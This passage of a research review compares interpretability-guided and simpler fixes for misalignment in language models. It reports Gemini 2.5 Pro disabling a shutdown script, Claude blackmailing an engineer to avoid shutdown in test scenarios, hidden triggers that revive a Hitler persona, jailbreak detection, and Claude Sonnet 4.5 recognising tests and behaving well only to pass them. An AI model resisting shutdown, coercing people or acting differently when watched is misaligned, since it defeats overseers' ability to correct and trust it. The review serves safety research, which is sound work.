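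Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, point out that an intervention could pass many tests of these methods simply by stopping the model from learning anything. To rule this out, they used training data that teaches a wanted trait together with an unwanted one. In one task, the data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. A successful method would produce a model that answers in French on any subject without becoming misaligned.

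Over nine tasks, preventive steering and inoculation prompting had the best average trade-offs among existing methods, while CAFT did worse. Inoculation prompting asks for the bad trait in the training prompts, so the model can link the trait to the prompt. The researchers' own method, which did better on average than all three, trains a small set of extra weights to produce the bad trait, freezes them during the main training, and then discards them. Random weights of the same size gave about the same results as ordinary training, so the effect depended on what the extra weights had learned.

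This method needs examples of the bad trait but no located direction, so it is an attribution-free baseline for CAFT and preventive steering. The confidence intervals are wide, so its advantage over preventive steering is uncertain.

### Penalizing the latents that cause misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's *BLOCK-EM* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for acting on located latents. They began much as Wang and colleagues did, with latents that changed during the training that caused misalignment. They then steered each candidate in both directions and kept latents that made the original model misbehave when steered one way and improved the misaligned model when steered the other. They chose 20 latents from an initial pool of 500.

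They fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on these latents. Let $z_k$ be a latent's activation in the model during training and $z_k^0$ its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^0-z_k)^2\Big]$$

where $K^+$ contains latents that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall. The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the harmful direction. If a latent in $K^+$ rises from 2 to 5, it adds $9\lambda$, but if it falls to 1, it adds nothing.

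Training Llama 3.1 8B on wrong financial advice made 40% of its answers to 29 held-out prompts misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing all layers above the penalized one prevented most of this incoherence, and misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%.

Penalizing the latents found with financial advice also worked for other subjects. Across six fields, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average. It also raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.72 percentage points and lowered performance on the training task by 4.14%. Penalizing 20 random latents had no effect. Penalizing the 20 latents whose activations had changed most helped only partly, which agrees with Dupre la Tour and Mossing's finding that a large change in activation is a poor guide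 to causes.

The penalty also reduced misalignment more than preventive steering, inoculation prompting or a general penalty for departing from the original model's outputs, at a similar level of task performance. But task performance here means continuing to give bad advice in the field used for training. Riché and colleagues argue that such tests favor methods that only limit how far the effects of training spread. The random control rules out the possibility that just any penalty of this kind would work, but it doesn't show that penalizing the chosen latents would still let a useful trait spread.

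The result also depends on stopping training early. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. The misbehavior disappeared when they replaced the penalized layer's activations with those of the original model, so the model had apparently begun to represent it there in directions that the penalty didn't cover. A second search found new latents with some control over the behavior, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. This resembles the compensation that McGrath and colleagues found after ablating layers, except that here the alternative developed during training.

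A behavior can also remain in a model that passes ordinary tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used inoculation prompting while training GPT-4.1 on data that normally leads it to identify as Hitler. In nine of ten runs, the trained model showed no sign of this without a system prompt. With the training instruction restored, which was only to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, the model identified as Hitler almost every time. Riché and colleagues found similar triggers after inoculation prompting, including prompts telling the model not to be evil, but found none after training with the basic version of their removable weights. Tests of any training-time fix should therefore include prompts that resemble the training conditions.

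### Inspecting preference data before training

All of these methods require a developer to know which behavior to prevent. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used sparse autoencoders to predict what a preference dataset would teach before training on it. They grouped latents that tend to be active together, then looked for groups that were more active in the chosen replies than in the rejected ones. They searched once across the whole dataset and once for differences that appeared only with certain kinds of prompt.

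They tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the preference data released with Olmo 3. The search of the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in how the groups of latents changed after training, and the prompt-specific search explained 58%. The whole-dataset search also found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after training. A language model reading the pairs might also have found these, as the judge did in the Goodfire study.

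To change what the model learned, Bhalla and colleagues compared data filtering, steering during training and a method called reward shaping. If $r$ is the reward for a reply and $s$ measures how strongly the reply shows an unwanted concept, training uses

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

instead of $r$. Reversing the sign strengthens a wanted concept. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusal of harmful requests without also increasing refusal of harmless ones. Steering on the chosen replies did poorly, and it weakened the effect of the refusal direction itself. The researchers suggest that training found a way around the intervention.

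The corrections were often less specific than the diagnosis. Targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually changed others too, such as tables and emojis. Corrections based on autoencoder latents had fewer of these side effects than those based on simple probes, but they also reduced the targeted formatting less.

The prompt-specific search found four other unwanted behaviors: flattering users who propose physics theories, writing questionable fan fiction, recognizing benchmark questions, and inventing links to sensitive resources. The best intervention for each behavior produced a statistically reliable reduction only for the invented links. The researchers also used a text search to remove the questionable fan fiction from the data, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it, perhaps because other fiction in the data encouraged the same behavior.

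## Comparing attribution-guided fixes with simpler ones

Bhalla and colleagues predicted much of what a model would learn from their preference data, but their corrections often failed or changed other behavior too. Before building a correction on an attribution, a developer needs to know whether a simpler correction would work as well. General comparisons suggest that it often would, at least when the developer already knows which behavior to change. Interpretability seems more useful for finding problems, and much of the dispute over its value for alignment is about how much this use matters.

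### Trying the simple fixes first

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving math problems in a computer terminal, and its instructions warned of a shutdown before the last problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

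Analyzing the activations of such a large model would have been expensive, so the researchers first read its written reasoning. The model appeared confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation.

The same order suits most fixes:

1. Collect the test cases before trying anything. Use some for tuning and leave the rest untouched until the end. Both sets need cases where the behavior would be right, such as valid refunds, to measure collateral damage.
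2. Change the prompt, or the software that assembles it.
3. Fine-tune in the ordinary way on corrected examples. If the cause seems to lie in the training data, have a language model read the data and pick out bad examples to remove.
4. Apply the attribution-guided fix, along with a random control of the same size.
5. Score the best version of each on the untouched cases, repeating any training with several random seeds.
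6. Audit the most promising versions in situations unlike any of those cases.

Each fix should get a similar amount of tuning, since comparing one hasty prompt with a steering vector tuned over 20 strengths would unfairly favor the vector. Prompts also need realistic tests. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against discrimination worked in simple prompts but failed when the prompts included ordinary details about the employer. A developer who releases a model's weights can't rely on a prompt, because users can delete it.

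Let $b_S$ be the rate of the unwanted behavior under the best attribution-free fix. As before, $b_A$ and $b_R$ are the rates after the attribution-guided fix and the random control. What attribution added is then

$$\min(b_S,\, b_R) - b_A$$

In the invented refund example, the rate of wrong offers was 6% after adding the sentence and 13% after removing transcripts by either method, so attribution's score was −7 percentage points. A difference near zero can still favor attribution if the guided fix does less damage or takes fewer resources. For data filtering, the resources needed depend on whether the developer already has good examples of the behavior, as the Goodfire study showed.

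### Why tuning and scoring need different cases

Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly offers late refunds on 20% of requests, and its developer tests 20 steering directions on 100 requests each. None of the directions has any real effect. The standard error of each measured rate is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/100}$, or 4 points. If the results vary independently, the lowest of the 20 rates will typically be around 12.5%, an apparent reduction of more than a third, even though the same direction would still average 20% on new requests.

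More generally, if $K$ candidates all have the same true effect and each measurement has standard error $\sigma$, then on average

$$\text{best measured reduction} \approx \text{true reduction} + c_K\,\sigma$$

where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.87 for 20 candidates and 2.51 for 100. Larger tests make the bias smaller, but only new cases remove it.

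This problem affects two results from earlier sections, the steering of Basu and colleagues' medical model and the 57% misalignment from the toxic persona latent. An increase from 0% to 57% is far too large to be noise, but a smaller effect found this way could be noise.

A developer who picks the best of 20 located directions should use the best of 20 random directions, tuned in the same way, as the control. If the control is a single random direction, the located direction could do better just because it was chosen from more candidates.

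### Steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a broad range of ways to control a model. Each method had to make the model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. The comparison covered 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. To keep tuning and scoring separate, it used five instructions per concept to choose among 14 steering strengths and another five to score the result. Methods that learn from examples had 144 per concept, partly written by a language model. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

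Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The researchers also tested how well most methods detect whether a text contains a concept.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
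|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three methods) | – | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
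| Gradient times input | 0.246 | – |

Prompting steered the models best, and all three kinds of fine-tuning beat every method that adds a direction to the activations. Answers steered with a sparse autoencoder scored 0.165 on average. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at least 83% of those answers scored zero, which means they failed completely on at least one of the three ratings. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following the instruction.

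The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. Galeone and colleagues measured the same gap between detection and control. The two gradient methods did worse than chance at detection. Reversing the gradient-times-input scores would have raised that method's AUROC to 0.754, so the scores contained some information but ran in the wrong direction.

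AxBench has limits as a test of behavioral fixes. It scores methods on adding a harmless topic, whereas most fixes have to remove a behavior. Prompting also had an advantage because instruction-tuned models are trained extensively to follow prompts, and it might not have that advantage against a habit that persists despite instructions. The latents were labeled by an automatic process that favors individual words over broader ideas, and Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels explain some of the poor scores. The main results also don't include a random direction for comparison.

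### Better labels for the same latents

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. A latent could be labeled "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely reached that share in other posts. They also required some sign that the latent could influence the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

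With these latents, steering the 9-billion-parameter model scored about as well on several forums as LoRA, the weakest of the three fine-tuning methods, did in AxBench. Prompting still did better. The researchers tuned their settings on one layer and seven forums, but scores generally improved at a second layer too, so the gain doesn't come only from that tuning.

The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, so the match with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, probably because the new ones are simpler, and LoRA might also have improved if Jørgensen and Hansen had retrained it.

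The researchers' steered answers included the intended concept almost as reliably as prompted answers did, so most of the remaining gap must come from answers that were less fluent or followed the instruction less well. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" and expect it to be less useful in a product than in research, where it can confirm what a latent represents.

Choosing latents that affect the output is a separate problem from labelling them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work suggesting that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer behavior. If this result holds, a developer could rule out many poor targets before testing them.

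### A linear probe that was hard to beat

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and then tested whether they helped with a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants to do harm. Some of these prompts included a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's refusals). The hardest test used different datasets and jailbreaks from those in training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025.

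An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used about 20 sparse autoencoder latents fitted the training data and did well on prompts similar to it, but they were clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Classifiers that used one latent couldn't fit the training data. The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn irrelevant details than a probe that uses the whole activation.

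The autoencoders did worse than the baseline probe partly because they discarded relevant information. A probe trained on their reconstructions of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower in AUROC on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The baseline was almost perfect, so the autoencoders couldn't have beaten it by a meaningful margin, but they could have matched it.

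*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested whether adding sparse autoencoders to a set of existing tools improves the best result. This is a fair test, and closer to a developer's question, because a developer can use more than one method. Autoencoders sometimes did best on individual datasets, but combinations that included them didn't consistently beat combinations of ordinary classifiers alone.

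A post about this project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes promising gains that repeatedly disappeared when the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to do better, looked harder for a good baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that the positive results in the literature, including the work on gender bias by Marks and colleagues, each come from a single example, with baselines of varying quality. The later experiments that deleted gendered words from the biographies support that concern.

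After these results, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that one task is weak evidence about others, and they don't conclude that the method is useless.

### When ordinary fine-tuning passes the test but not the audit

Simple fixes can also look more effective than they are. In one set of tests, Claude plays an AI agent with a strong goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to prevent this misbehavior, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4, by changing the training data without using attribution.

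The researchers first generated scenarios that closely resembled the tests and fine-tuned the model on transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, but this had surprisingly little effect. They then produced better replies by adding instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and deleted those instructions before training. Finally, they tried different data, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

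| Fine-tuning data | Size (million tokens) | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, replies with careful reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The last two models did equally well on these tests, but not in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehavior. In that audit, training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A developer who looked only at the first tests would have thought the two fixes equally good and might have released the worse one. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on data similar to a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

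The two datasets differ in how their replies were written, as well as in their distance from the test. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, misalignment in the tests was 19%, so well-written replies were essential. The researchers don't report an audit of similar dilemmas with replies rewritten in the same way, which would help separate the two explanations.

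Ordinary fine-tuning left misalignment between 19% and about 1%, depending on the data. An attribution-guided fix that reached 10% would have done better than the first attempt but much worse than the best ones. A study that compares attribution with fine-tuning on a first draft of the data may therefore credit attribution with an advantage that better data would remove.

The researchers also investigated the cause of the misbehavior without attribution. They considered whether training had rewarded it, whether it had spread from training in other skills, or whether safety training hadn't covered agents with tools. Most of the safety data was ordinary conversations. Improving the data helped, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. This favored the third explanation. In one test, misalignment was also higher when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude,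 which is consistent with the model falling back on what it had learned about fictional AIs.

Audits are also tests, however, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that its audits are proxies for real-world misalignment. The paper, which covers fixes that AI agents proposed for ten problems, also didn't test whether the improvements would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

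### Finding a problem and repairing it

Interpretability has done better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's change of direction, Nanda describes sparse autoencoders as good at suggesting unexpected explanations. He reports that they perform worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know the concept they want to detect or change.

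In the DeepMind study of harmful prompts, for example, researchers found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could score well by using punctuation. Correcting this and other formatting differences before the final comparison helped the linear probe as well.

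That repair was simple data cleaning, without steering or editing, and the autoencoder was used to find the flaw. Its usefulness for this still needs to be compared with a baseline, because Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by reading the texts that most activate an ordinary probe. Anthropic's auditing test, described earlier, included such a baseline, and tools that read activations helped agents that had no access to the training data.

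Researchers can also discover problems with the tests themselves. According to Nanda and colleagues, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, misalignment in the existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction from the difference in activations between prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe real use. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

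The steering was useful because it revealed misbehavior that the tests had missed, but nobody would use it as a repair, since it made the model's behavior worse. Steering can damage a model in other ways, so interpreting the 8% correctly requires a control, such as subtracting other vectors of the same size. The method was very simple, and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it.

An attribution-guided repair should beat a prompt on held-out cases. An attribution tool for finding problems should help investigators find more real problems in a given time, with few false leads, than they would by reading transcripts and searching the training data. A tool that does this is useful even if the eventual fix is one sentence in a prompt.

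### Judging interpretability by what it makes possible

Orgad and colleagues think interpretability researchers should judge their work by the actions it leads to. They count work as actionable if it informs a decision outside interpretability research that people wouldn't otherwise have made. They rate it on how precisely it specifies the action and how well that action has been tested. They also want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, because researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

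One of the examples from Orgad and colleagues is close to an attribution-guided fix. Agia and colleagues used influence functions to find harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data, and got the best results then available with 33% of the original data. Another example shows a weakness in the definition, which is that an insight can inspire a useful method without being a reliable guide to using it. Orgad and colleagues cite the editing of facts as a precise, well-tested action, and the idea that feed-forward blocks act as a memory did lead to working editors. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact was almost no help in choosing where to edit it.

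The usual objection is that nobody can tell in advance which basic research will prove useful. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defended curiosity-driven work on these grounds in 2025. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Orgad and colleagues reply that they only want the field to keep track of which papers have an immediate use, and don't require every paper to have one.

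Google DeepMind went further and moved its team from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks to working on measurable tasks that stand in for problems it expects from more capable AI. For open-ended exploration, the team recommends checking after about two weeks whether the findings make anything possible. Nanda and colleagues accept that this could miss some breakthroughs, but they expect the field to do plenty of basic research anyway because many researchers prefer it. Their own experience supports the change. They consider their first months of improving autoencoders largely uninformative, because they learned little from lower reconstruction error about what the tool could do.

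### Whether alignment will need it

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic. In a 2025 article, they call the search for mechanistic interpretability misguided. They argue that large neural networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, whose behavior nobody should expect to explain through a manageable list of small parts. They prefer to study broad patterns of activation from the top down. A commenter on the DeepMind post linked to the article and called the field's change of direction entirely foreseeable.

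Nanda concedes much of this. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he described the project's most ambitious version as probably dead, because he saw no way to understand advanced models deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy them. But the argument applies mainly to complete explanations. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 was a broad pattern of the kind Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying, and interpretability researchers used it without explaining the rest of the model. The two sides disagree less about such methods than about the value of reverse-engineering models in detail.

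Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the opposite case in a 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability. He expects interpretability to become essential because a capable model could hide its aims from anyone who looks only at its behavior. The 0% result for Sonnet 4.5 is good evidence that behavior can become less informative as models improve. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve, and that behavioral tests therefore can never fully establish it.

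But needing such a method doesn't mean that one will exist. Orgad and colleagues themselves say that showing a model contains no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem, even when its weights are public. Behavior is also still useful evidence, since the audit that exposed the limits of training on similar dilemmas examined only what the models did.

Amodei makes a more convincing case for using interpretability to check models than to repair them. He wants it to test alignment independently of the methods developers use to train a model, which limits its use in repair. If a developer fine-tunes a model until a probe stops detecting deception, the model may have become honest, or the probe may have stopped working. To tell which, the developer would need another check that was not used in the training.
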